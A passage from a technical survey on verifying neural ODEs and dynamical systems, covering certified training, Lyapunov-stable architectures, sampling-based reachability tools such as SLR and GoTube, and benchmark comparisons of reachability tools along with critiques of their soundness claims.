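Their construction also depends on strong expansion. Each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches size 1 after about 27 shifts. A rotation, by contrast, does not increase distances. They believe, but have not proved, that networks that never increase distances avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases.

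### Training against the enclosure

Training can also restrict the dynamics. Certified training reduces the prediction error at each data point, as ordinary training does, but it also bounds the outputs over a small box around the point and penalises the network if those bounds are poor. For a neural ODE, each training step has to carry these boxes through the differential equation and compute how the resulting bounds depend on the weights. DiffReach makes this possible by keeping its calculation differentiable.

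The penalty acts on the computed bound, so the solver's weaknesses can influence what the network learns. Take the leaky two-neuron network with adjustable positive weights a and w:

x₁′ = −ax₁ − w·tanh(x₂)
x₂′ = −ax₂ + w·tanh(x₁)

Near the origin the states rotate at rate w and shrink at rate a. A box that the solver redraws at every short step follows r′ = −ar + w·tanh(r), so a small box grows whenever w is greater than a. Penalising the box's size therefore pushes training towards w ≤ a. A full turn takes 2π/w, so the true set shrinks by a factor of e^(2πa/w) per turn, which is at least 535 when w ≤ a. The trained network then can't represent a lightly damped oscillation, even though Lohner's method could bound one tightly.

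*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* makes the bound cheap enough to include in every training step. The network is a difference Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two subnetworks with non-negative weights and increasing activations, so neither output can fall when an input rises. If l and u are the lower and upper corners of an input box, the outputs lie between

Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l)

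The training loss is the squared prediction error plus β times the size of this enclosure. The penalty matters because the same function can have several decompositions with enclosures of different sizes. On [0, 2], for example, 1 − |x − 1| equals x − 2·max(x − 1, 0), which gives the enclosure [−2, 2]. It also equals min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), which gives [−1, 1].

The true range is [0, 1], but no decomposition of this kind can give bounds that tight. The paper proves that the enclosure is at least as large as the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. This function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its enclosure has size at least 2.

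The table shows the effect of β on two test problems, a sum of sine waves with a small linear term and a model of two connected water tanks. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the network explains. The size ratio compares the enclosure with the range of sampled outputs.

| β | R², sine waves | Size ratio, sine waves | R², tanks | Size ratio, tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 0.9999 | 1.88 |
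| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes almost all the excess with little loss of accuracy. A larger penalty can shrink the enclosure further only by making the function itself vary less, which worsens the fit.

The architecture reduces accuracy even without the penalty. For four-layer networks on the sine waves, R² falls from 0.9998 for an unconstrained network to 0.9895. The unexplained share of the variance rises about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1.05%, though the paper treats such differences as small.

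These networks predict the state after a fixed time step, so they are not neural ODEs. In the only test over several steps, the solver used each enclosure as the next input box, and the bounds on the water tanks stayed close to the sampled states. But in that system a higher level in one tank never lowers the level in the other, and boxes do not wrap under that condition.

A mixed-monotone network can represent a rotation by an eighth of a turn exactly, and the formula then gives the tightest box around the rotated square. But feeding this box back in at every step re-boxes the set each time, which causes the same 16-fold growth per full turn. A loss that measures only one step doesn't capture this growth.

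### Networks that are stable by construction

Stability means that trajectories that start near an equilibrium stay near it, and asymptotic stability means they also converge to it. Neither property prevents wrapping. In the leaky network, every positive a makes the origin asymptotically stable, but small boxes still grow if w is greater than a, because re-boxing loses the cancellation between the two neurons.

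A stable network can still help if the solver knows why it is stable. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along trajectories. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, train V together with the dynamics. They start from an arbitrary network f₀ and replace its component along the gradient of V. If n is the unit vector in the gradient's direction, the model is

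f = f₀ − n(nᵀf₀) − n·ω·(1 − V²)

where ω is another trained function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. The first two terms leave V unchanged, so along every trajectory

V′ = −‖∇V‖·ω·(1 − V²)

This is negative wherever V lies between 0 and 1, so all trajectories that start with V < 1 converge to the origin. Each region V ≤ c with c < 1 is also invariant under the trained model, and the solver can intersect its enclosures with that region.

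The architecture also gives a bound without any time steps. It defines V(x) as ‖g(x) − g(0)‖²/2, where the network g multiplies distances by at least m and at most L. It also ensures that ω is at least k‖x‖ for a chosen k > 0. From these conditions we get

V′ ≤ −(2km/L)·(1 − V²)·V

For a starting ball of radius R around the origin, V is at most V₀ = L²R²/2. If V₀ < 1, then

‖x(t)‖ ≤ (L/m)·R·e^(−(km/L)(1 − V₀²)t)

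This ball shrinks over time and involves no wrapping, but it can start too large. With L = 2 and m = 0.5, its initial radius is 4R. The paper recommends a small k, which also makes the guaranteed decay slow. It computes no enclosures, so it provides no measurements of how tight such bounds would be.

Training first fits f₀ alone to measured trajectories. The full objective then adds three terms. The first is the trajectory error inside the region V < 1. The second penalises measured trajectories that start outside this region and enter it, which pushes the region to expand. The third penalises trajectories that start inside and leave, which pushes it to contract.

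On three systems with two state variables, the learned region classified between 96.5% and 98.8% of starting states correctly. But for a model of two connected power generators, about 3% of the states inside the learned region did not converge in the true system. The guarantee covers the trained model, so a developer would have to bound that model's error relative to the true system separately.

The effect on accuracy depends on the system. For a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the mean relative error of the trajectories was 0.018, compared with 0.603 for an older architecture that forces every state to converge. In the true system, only states in a bounded region converge, so the older architecture distorts the others. For the generators, the older architecture had the lower error, 0.075 compared with 0.162. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change is enough to make the generator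 system converge from every starting state.

The design also excludes some dynamics. It allows only one equilibrium, at a known position, and no closed orbit inside the region V < 1, because V would have to decrease along the whole orbit and still return to its starting value. It therefore cannot represent the original two-neuron network in that region. For systems that converge, the model can provably approximate the dynamics as closely as desired, provided that the networks for V and ω can approximate all admissible functions. It is still an open question whether the networks used in the paper can do so.

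## Estimating the bound by sampling, with a statistical guarantee

A developer who can accept a small chance of error can estimate the bound from simulations. Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) for this. Like bloating, it surrounds the centre trajectory with a ball or ellipsoid. To find the radius, it searches for the starting state that the flow carries farthest from the centre.

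### Searching the surface of the starting ball

Let d(x) be the distance at time t between the trajectory from x and the centre trajectory. SLR measures it in the volume-minimising metric from LRT-NG. The radius must be at least m*, the maximum of d over the starting ball.

The search only needs to cover the surface of the ball. The flow and its inverse are both continuous, so the flow maps interior points to interior points and the surface to the boundary of the reachable set. An interior point of the reachable set always has another point of the set slightly farther from the centre. The farthest state therefore lies on the boundary, and its trajectory began on the surface. In the two-neuron example, the search covers a circle instead of a disc.

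For each time t, SLR works as follows:

1. Draw a random point on the surface. If no earlier search has covered it, follow the gradient of d from there to a local maximum.
2. Let m̄ be the largest distance found so far.
3. Around each visited point x, mark a cap of the surface as covered. Its radius is r = (μm̄ − d(x))/λ, where μ > 1 is a tolerance that the user chooses and λ bounds the stretching factor over the cap.
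4. Stop when the probability that some cap contains the worst starting point reaches 1 − γ.

The caps are valid because d can change by at most λr over a distance r. Every point y in the cap therefore satisfies

d(y) ≤ d(x) + λr = μm̄

The gradient search helps by raising m̄, which enlarges every cap. Computing the gradient requires the deformation gradient F, which SLR integrates forwards along with the trajectory. Gruenbacher and colleagues say this halves the time taken by the usual method for neural ODEs, which needs a second, backward pass.

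SLR computes the enclosure for each time from the original ball, not from the previous enclosure. This means any excess in one enclosure can't carry over to the next, and a computer can process all the times in parallel. Only the ordinary solver's error still builds up along each simulated trajectory.

### What μ and γ guarantee

The radius is μm̄, and the guarantee is

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ

The probability refers to the random choice of samples. With γ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs would give a ball that contains every state reachable at time t. Since m̄ can't exceed m*, the radius is never more than μ times the smallest possible one. The text uses μm̄ as the radius, but the published pseudocode returns m̄, which would leave out reachable states.

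In the two-neuron example, the disc around the starting box has radius 0.1414, and points that start on its edge stay between 0.1413 and 0.1416 from the origin. With μ = 1.1, the bounding ball has a radius of about 0.155, which is too large to prove that x₁ stays below 0.15. With μ = 1.05, the radius is less than 0.1487, which is small enough. Gruenbacher and colleagues recommend starting with a large μ and reducing it only if the ball overlaps the unsafe set.

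They also claim that the guarantee holds for the whole reachtube, but this doesn't follow from a guarantee at each separate time. If SLR draws new samples for each of 50 times and each ball is correct with probability exactly 0.95, all 50 are correct with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To be 95% sure that all 50 are correct, the user can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the times, setting γ = 0.001 for each. This takes only 2.3 times as many samples, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

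The states between the chosen times also need a bound. In the two-neuron safety task, if the chosen times are 0.01 apart, no state can move more than 0.0008 from its position at the nearest one, so a radius of 0.1487 still leaves a margin. There are 700 such times up to the horizon of 7. Dividing γ = 0.05 among them raises the number of samples per time from about 200 to about 650.

### How many samples are enough

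The sample bound considers only the smallest cap that can occur. If a random sample lands within this cap's radius of the worst point, its own cap contains that point. The chance p of this is the cap's share of the surface. Gruenbacher and colleagues replace the curved cap by a flat disc of radius ρ, which has a slightly smaller area. For a starting ball of radius δ₀ in n dimensions,

p = (1/(2√π)) · Γ(n/2)/Γ((n+1)/2) · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹

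where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. All N samples miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so it is enough to take

N = ln γ / ln(1 − p)

If the flow stretches all directions equally and λ is exact, μ = 1.1 gives a ratio ρ/δ₀ of roughly 0.1. In three dimensions, p is then 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, and γ = 0.05 requires −2.996/−0.002503, or about 1,200 samples.

| Dimension | Chance per sample | Samples for 95% |
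|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 million |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 trillion |

These are upper limits, because many caps are larger than the smallest one and the gradient search may find the worst point early. But the exponential growth with dimension is a weakness, and Gruenbacher and colleagues name it as the main issue for future work.

The paper describes SLR as free of the wrapping effect because it uses interval arithmetic only to compute the caps. This is true of the enclosures, but not of the bound on λ, which requires SLR to integrate the equation for F with intervals from time zero to t. Wrapping makes λ too large and the caps too small, so SLR needs more samples. Doubling λ multiplies the sample bound by 4 in three dimensions and by 2,048 in twelve.

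The original SLR paper contained no experiments. In *GoTube*, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) implemented SLR and found that its running time became very long even on a simple car model. Their tool, also called GoTube, is a faster version of SLR.

### GoTube's estimate of the Lipschitz constant

GoTube drops the interval arithmetic. At each sample x it computes the stretching factor λₓ, the norm of F at that point, with an ordinary solver. It then estimates from the samples how quickly this factor changes between starting points. For pairs of samples a and b, it computes

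|λₐ − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖

and fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to the largest results. A high quantile of this distribution, raised to allow for the limited number of samples and the imperfect fit, serves as the bound Δλ. At distance r from x, the stretching factor should then be at most λₓ + Δλ·r, so the cap radius solves

λₓr + Δλ·r² = μm̄ − d(x)

GoTube also replaces the gradient search with more random samples, which a graphics processor can simulate in large batches. It stores the sampled states and moves each one forward to the next time, so it doesn't have to repeat each simulation from time zero. This doesn't reintroduce wrapping, because the stored states are single points rather than enclosures.

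According to the *GoTube* code's documentation, μ = 1.5 means that the ball's radius is 1.5 times the distance to the farthest sample. In 16 dimensions, this factor alone multiplies the ball's volume by 657, while μ = 1.1 multiplies it by 4.6.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

SLR's interval bound on λ holds at every point of a cap. GoTube's estimate holds for most pairs of points, and a small region with unusual behaviour can escape it. Consider

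x₁′ = −x₁ + tanh(2x₁)
x₂′ = −x₂
x₃′ = −x₃

States with x₁ > 0 converge to x₁ ≈ 0.957, and states with x₁ < 0 converge to x₁ ≈ −0.957. If the starting ball has radius 0.1 and centre (0.0999, 0, 0), only 1/2,000 of its surface has x₁ < 0, so a thousand random samples miss that region 61% of the time. When they do, the sampled trajectories are almost at the same point at late times, 1.9 away from the missed states. A cap in SLR can extend into the missed region only if the radius μm̄ also covers the states that start there. GoTube has to estimate the risk of missing distant states from whichever samples happen to lie near x₁ = 0, where the flow separates neighbouring states.

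The published theorem reflects this limitation. Gruenbacher and colleagues define GoTube's m* as the maximum over a finite set of m points in the starting ball, whereas SLR's m* is the maximum over the whole ball. A bound for those points doesn't automatically hold for the rest of the ball.

A separate problem is that GoTube's stopping rule computes confidence from the cap radii, the dimension and the radius of the starting ball, but ignores where the caps are. Under the formula from SLR's proof, a cap that covers 1% of the surface counts as having a 1% chance of containing the worst point. That is correct for caps of one fixed size, such as the smallest caps in the sample bound. But the actual caps are largest around points that the flow carries only a short way, and these tend to be far from the worst point.

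For example, suppose that a flow in 12 dimensions leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the others almost to zero. With μ = 1.1, the radius is large enough only if some sample's first coordinate differs from the centre's by at least 1/1.1 of the starting radius. About one random sample in 60,000 meets this condition. After roughly 1,000 samples, the formula applied to the actual caps would give 95% confidence that the radius is large enough, but the true chance is below 2%, and the radius would typically be around 10% too small. Even with 10,000 samples, the chance is only about 15%. SLR's gradient search would avoid the error here by moving directly to the worst point.

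A user could make the proof valid again by treating every cap as if it were the size of the smallest one. This would require the number of samples listed in the table, up to 2.5 trillion in 12 dimensions.

Both methods also assume that the simulated trajectories are exact. They use ordinary solvers and add no allowance for truncation or rounding error, so the result would not be a sound enclosure even if γ were zero.

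### Benchmarks, horizons and run times

The first tests of GoTube used the models, starting radii and time horizons from the LRT-NG paper by Gruenbacher and colleagues. The models included five classical systems and two neural controllers for a cart that balances a pole. One controller was a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), and the other was a liquid time-constant network (LTC), whose neurons respond at speeds that depend on their input. Each run could take up to an hour on a computer with 12 virtual processors and one graphics processor.

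With μ = 1.1, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% hardly changed the average volume of the balls. It went from 9.9 × 10⁻³⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³³ for the CT-RNN controller and stayed at 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the Brusselator. This is expected because the radius is always 1.1 times the largest sampled distance. A higher confidence level requires more samples but doesn't widen the margin, so a user can't judge the strength of the guarantee from the size of the tube.

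Further tests used longer horizons and larger starting sets:

| Model | Starting radius | Time span | Confidence | Average volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.005 | 0–3.5 s | 99% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Robot arm | 0.005 | 3.5–40 s | 99% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Robot arm | 0.05 | 0–2.5 s | 99% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Robot arm | 0.5 | 0–0.1 s | 99% | 0.45 |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | as in the LRT-NG tests | 0–10 s | 95% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
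| Cart-pole, LTC | as in the LRT-NG tests | 0–10 s | 95% | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

On both cart-pole models, every deterministic tool in the comparison broke down before 10 seconds. GoTube's balls also grew. For the CT-RNN controller, their average volume over 10 seconds was about 10¹⁴ times the average over the first second. Each ball's radius is at most 1.1 times the largest sampled distance, so the growth comes from trajectories that actually move apart.

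For the car model, GoTube took one hour and 20,000 samples to compute a tube with a 40-second horizon at 99% confidence. After the first time step, each step took roughly the same time, so the total run time grew linearly with the horizon.

The last experiment varied μ on three models with CT-RNNs that, according to the paper, no other tool could handle. Two were controllers, tested over 10 seconds, and the third was a network with 16 state variables, trained on data and tested over 2 seconds. A smaller μ gave much tighter tubes but took longer, up to about 400 minutes on one of the controllers. For the 16-variable network, the smallest volume is given as 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the text but 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in a caption, so the result is hard to use.

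These experiments show that GoTube runs on larger models and for longer horizons, but they don't test its stated confidence. Testing that would mean repeating the calculation many times on a system with a known m*, such as the two-neuron network or the 12-dimensional flow above, and counting how often the radius falls below m*.

### A statistical tube as a signal to call for help

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube to train robot controllers. In interactive imitation learning, a novice network controls the robot and an expert takes over when necessary. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict when the novice would deviate from the expert. TubeDAgger instead computes a tube around the expert's trajectories before training. The expert takes over when the state is too far from the tube's centre, for instance beyond 80% of the radius, and the novice resumes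 once the state is back within 50%.

The tubes started from a radius of 0.1 and took between ten minutes and three hours to compute. On a simulated inverted pendulum, control switched 32 times on average before the novice learned the task, compared with 1,426 times for LazyDAgger, an earlier method. On a simulated running robot, the numbers were 84 and 536, but the trained novice scored about 10% lower.

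The confidence level was only 80%. The tolerance μ is 1.1 in the main text but 1.0 in the appendix, and GoTube's theorem requires μ to be greater than 1. Neither the low confidence level nor the discrepancy in μ matters much for this purpose, because if the tube is too small, the expert takes over more often than necessary, and the method can be judged by how well the novice learns.

In the paper's appendix, Lemmel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that if a tube for the trained novice lies inside the expert's tube, the novice is as safe as the expert, with the probability that the novice's tube is correct. But because of its shape and the factor μ, the expert's tube also contains states that the expert never visits, and some of these could be unsafe. The conclusion therefore requires a check, optional in TubeDAgger, that the whole expert tube avoids the unsafe set.

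### What a 95% statement allows in a safety argument

Suppose a method with a valid 95% guarantee produces a ball that avoids the unsafe set. The developer can then say that a procedure with at most a 5% chance of error found no unsafe state. If the ball is correct, every trajectory from the starting set is safe at that time. If it isn't, the guarantee doesn't limit how many trajectories are unsafe or how far outside the ball they go. So the guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of trajectories are safe, or that the system fails 5% of the time.

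Other statistical methods give bounds that hold for most starting states. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method for ordinary networks. It chooses the number of samples so that, with a stated confidence 1 − γ, the estimated output range is correct for at least a fraction R of the inputs. For a one-sided bound, the largest of N sampled values is enough if Rᴺ ≤ γ. With R = 0.999 and γ = 0.05, this takes 2,995 samples, regardless of the number of dimensions.

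Sampling takes less computation because its guarantee is weaker. In the first safety task for the two-neuron network, about one starting state in 4,000 reached the unsafe region. A bound that holds for 99.9% of starting states can miss all of these. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) likewise notes that, for learned controllers, a bound on the rate of violations over a distribution of trajectories need not cover the worst case. Such a bound may be enough for an engineer if starting states occur at random with the assumed frequencies. It offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the one perturbation that changes an image's label.

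A developer can reduce the sampling error with modest extra computation. Two independent runs at 95% confidence are both wrong at most 0.25% of the time, so the larger of the two balls is correct with at least 99.75% probability. Lowering γ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the bound on the number of samples by only 4.6. Neither step helps against a wrong Lipschitz estimate, a faulty stopping rule or an inaccurate solver, since these can affect every run in the same way.

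If a safety argument relies on 1,000 certificates at 95% confidence, as many as 50 may be wrong on average. Intersecting a sound enclosure with a statistical ball gives a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable states only with the ball's confidence. If the solver then uses this set to bound the next Jacobian, every later enclosure depends on the ball being correct.

Sound enclosures need no such accounting, because any number of them hold together. Where certainty is required, a developer can still sample to find counterexamples, choose a metric, or estimate how much of a sound bound is excess. An error in the samples can then waste time or loosen the bound, but it can't invalidate the proof.

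## Judging a claimed bound: tool comparisons and soundness errors

A paper on a reachability tool usually claims that the tool's enclosures are smaller than those of other tools. This claim can mislead if the measure of size hides what matters for safety, or if an enclosure is small because it misses reachable states.

### LRT-NG and its competitors in 2020

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared LRT-NG with its predecessor LRT, with CAPD, which uses Lohner's method, and with Flow*, which uses Taylor models. The table gives the average enclosure volume up to the horizon. "Failed" means the volume blew up before the horizon. The figures come from the fourth-order versions, except for the quadcopter and the neural ODE controller (second order) and the LTC controller (first order).

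| Model (dimension) | Step | Horizon | Radius | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 0.01 | 9 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 0.01 | 40 | 0.01 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Robot arm (4) | 0.01 | 40 | 0.005 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | failed |
| Dubins car (3) | 0.00125 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 385 |
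| Cardiac cell (2) | 0.01 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cart-pole, linear controller (4) | 0.001 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | failed |
| Quadcopter (17) | 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.005 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ | failed |
| Cart-pole, neural ODE controller (12) | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | failed | failed | failed |
| Cart-pole, LTC controller (12) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | failed | failed | failed |

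In the last two models, a continuous-time network of eight neurons controls a cart with four state variables. Only LRT-NG reached the time horizon on either model. With the neural ODE controller, Flow* and CAPD got no further than time 0.135. With the LTC controller, CAPD reached almost 0.33, so LRT-NG's lead was smaller. LRT-NG's horizon on this model is 0.35 in the results table but 0.57 in the paper's text.

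On the classical models, the ranking depends on the settings. Flow* at order 4 was tighter than LRT-NG on the Brusselator, the Van der Pol oscillator and the Dubins car, but at order 2 it was looser on all three. CAPD was also tighter than LRT-NG on the Dubins car. On the cardiac model, increasing the starting radius from 0.0001 to 0.001 reversed the result. LRT-NG's bounds blew up first, then CAPD's, while Flow*'s stayed tight to the end.

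The horizon matters just as much. On the Brusselator, Flow* had the tightest tube up to time 9, but that tube blew up before time 10, whereas CAPD's lasted until 19.1 and LRT-NG's until 22.6. Flow* would therefore appear as a failure in a table with a horizon of 15.

Gruenbacher and colleagues say that LRT-NG is moderately faster than Flow* and that CAPD is much faster than both, but they give no run times. They isolate the effect of intersecting the ellipsoid and the ball only in the Van der Pol plot, not in the table of volumes.

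### From a volume to a width

A volume of 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ sounds tiny, but it is a product of twelve widths. To compare models of different dimensions, divide the volume V by the starting volume V₀ and take the n-th root:

growth per dimension = (V/V₀)^(1/n)

For the neural ODE controller, n is 12 and the radius is 10⁻⁴. If the starting set is a box, V₀ is (2 × 10⁻⁴)¹², or 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The ratio is 9.5 × 10¹⁷, and its twelfth root is about 31. If the starting set is a ball, V₀ is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ and the twelfth root is about 61. The paper's theory starts from a ball, but its table lists a radius "in each dimension", which fits a box better.

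The last column below gives the same root of the ratio of the tightest competing tool's volume to LRT-NG's. A value below 1 means the competitor's bound was tighter.

| Model | Growth per dimension, box start | Growth per dimension, ball start | Tightest competitor's width relative to LRT-NG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
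| Dubins car | 25 | 32 | 0.70 |
| Cardiac cell | 0.30 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| Cart-pole, linear controller | 0.46 | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| Quadcopter | – | – | 27 |
| Cart-pole, neural ODE controller | 31 | 61 | – |
| Cart-pole, LTC controller | 10 | 20 | – |

The neural ODE controller has the third-smallest volume of the nine models but the largest growth. LRT-NG's and CAPD's volumes for the quadcopter differ by a factor of about 10²⁴, which is a factor of 27 in width.

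The quadcopter has no growth figures because, according to the paper's appendix, eight of its 17 coordinates start from exact values. The starting box therefore has zero volume, and any later volume is infinitely larger. But the results table lists a radius of 0.005 for every coordinate.

These growth figures describe an average over time, not the final enclosure. Suppose the width grows exponentially by a factor G between the start and the horizon. The average volume is then

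V₀·(Gⁿ − 1)/(n ln G)

For the neural ODE controller, this gives G ≈ 43 when the initial set is a box and G ≈ 86 when it is a ball. An average can also fail to show that a tube is about to blow up, since the sharp growth may begin just after the horizon.

### What a volume hides

A square with sides of 0.2 and a strip 4 long and 0.01 wide have the same area, 0.04. If both are centred on the origin and the unsafe states are those with x₁ ≥ 0.15, the square proves safety. The strip fails if its long side lies along the first axis, because it reaches x₁ = 2.

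In the cart-pole models, eight of the twelve coordinates are the internal states of neurons, and a safety requirement would normally concern only the cart and the pole. An overall growth of 31 per dimension could mean that each neuron coordinate grew by a factor of 10 and each of the four physical coordinates by a factor of 312, so a reader who cares about the pole's angle needs the bound on that angle.

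Differences in shape can distort a comparison too. In 12 dimensions, a ball has about 1/3,000 the volume of the box around it, although both give the same bound on every coordinate. Gruenbacher and colleagues give a formula for the volume of an ellipsoid but don't explain how they measured the other tools' sets. If those sets were boxes, shape alone could account for a factor of 2.2 per dimension on the quadcopter, out of a total of 27.

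A large volume may also be correct, because the true set can grow. The trace of the Jacobian J, which earlier gave the constant area in the two-neuron example, also gives the true set's volume in general:

V(t)/V₀ = average over all starting states of exp(∫₀ᵗ trace J ds)

A user can estimate this average from simulations. In the leaky two-neuron network the trace is −2 everywhere, so the area of the true reachable set shrinks by a factor of 22,000 in five time units. The re-boxed enclosure settles at an area of 14.7, and all of its growth is overestimation.

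For the same neural ODE controller, radius and horizon, GoTube's statistical ball had an average volume of 1.2 × 10⁻³³ at 99% confidence. By this rough comparison, LRT-NG's tube is about 3.5 times as wide in each dimension, so much of the growth seems to come from trajectories moving apart.

### NNVODE and later comparisons

Two years later, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with Flow*, GoTube and JuliaReach, a toolbox that also offers Taylor models. They allowed two hours per run. The table gives computing times in seconds. The spirals start with an uncertainty of 0.1, the attractor with 0.01 and the cart-pole with 0.0001.

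| Model | Horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | timed out | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 1 | timed out | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cart-pole | 2 | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

The comparison gives the sizes of the sets only in plots. JuliaReach produced the smallest sets on every model except the linear spiral, and GoTube usually produced the largest, partly because it was run with a generous tolerance of μ = 1.5.

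The cart-pole in this comparison comes from the LRT-NG paper, but the controller is not specified. If it was one of the two neural controllers, JuliaReach and NNVODE both got past the point LRT-NG reached in 2020, and JuliaReach took only about half a minute.

Flow*'s timeouts are weaker evidence than they look, because a specialist might have found settings that work. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that they are not experts on every tool and tried about three to five combinations of settings per model.

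In their other tests, computation time rose quickly with the number of nonlinear coordinates. They added extra coordinates to a model of a damped oscillator, a common way to let a neural ODE learn more complicated functions. With fixed steps and zonotopes, the computation took 34 seconds in two dimensions, 146 in three and 441 in four. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the difference was visible only in enlarged plots. This method took 654 seconds in two dimensions and timed out in four.

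Computation time depended on more than network size. Among random networks with two nonlinear neural ODE layers, one with five states per layer took 1,226 seconds, while a larger one, also with five states, took 244 seconds.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark was proved safe both with the cars' original equations and with learned models in their place. The computation took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE, and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one. The original equations gave the smallest reachable set, and the linear model gave the largest.

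NNVODE handled far larger image classifiers. The biggest had 2,704 state coordinates, and NNVODE certified all 50 test images at every perturbation size, in roughly 4 to 29 minutes per image. But the neural ODE layer in each classifier was linear and so caused no wrapping. The result is therefore little evidence that NNVODE can handle nonlinear layers of that size.

More recent comparisons add other methods but use similarly small nonlinear models. In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) compared interval boxes with CORA's zonotopes and NNV 2.0's star sets, again on a spiral and a fixed-point attractor. The boxes took less computation but were looser. The TNODEV tests on handwritten digits showed the same trade-off.

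### The exact flow or the solver's output

A bound on the exact flow may not cover a program that solves the equation approximately. In the two-neuron example, no exact trajectory reaches x₁ ≥ 0.15. But if the deployed program uses Euler steps of 0.1, each step pushes the state outwards by about 0.5%, because it follows a tangent to an almost circular path. By time 2.4, a trajectory from a corner reaches x₁ ≈ 0.159, and after a full turn the largest coordinate is about 0.19. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with the same step differs from the exact flow by only about a millionth after a full turn.

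Whether a bound should cover the exact flow or the solver's output depends on the model's purpose. If the equation describes a physical system, such as a car, the exact flow is the natural thing to bound. If the neural ODE classifies images, the solver's output is the answer the user sees. NNVODE bounds the exact flow in both cases.

Adaptive solvers complicate verification because they choose each step size from an error estimate that depends on the input. Two almost identical images can lead to different sequences of steps, and a box of images can lead to infinitely many. In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier verification work for ignoring this. Their tool, GAINS, bounds the solver's output.

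GAINS requires a modified solver that can only multiply or divide its step by a fixed whole number α. Let δ be the estimated error divided by the tolerance, and p the order of the method. After each attempted step of length h, the solver does one of three things:

- If δ ≤ α⁻ᵖ, it accepts the step and continues with αh, since the error should stay within the tolerance.
- If α⁻ᵖ < δ ≤ 1, it accepts the step and keeps h.
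- If δ > 1, it rejects the step and tries again with h/α.

For a box of inputs, GAINS computes an interval for δ. If the interval crosses a threshold, different inputs may lead to different decisions, so GAINS has to follow every possible decision. Suppose α = 2 and the solver starts at time 0 with a step of 1/2. If the interval for δ contains 1, some inputs may move on to time 1/2 while others stay at time 0 and try a step of 1/4.

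The number of such paths grows exponentially with the horizon T. GAINS therefore merges all paths that arrive at the same time with the same step size, and stores one enclosure that covers all their states. The number of solver steps then grows only like T² log² T. Merging makes the calculation feasible, but it can loosen the bound.

The resulting guarantee applies to a model that runs with the modified solver. This solver may need up to α times as many steps as an ordinary adaptive one, although the two performed similarly in a test on a conventional nonlinear equation.

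### Simulations as a lower bound on size

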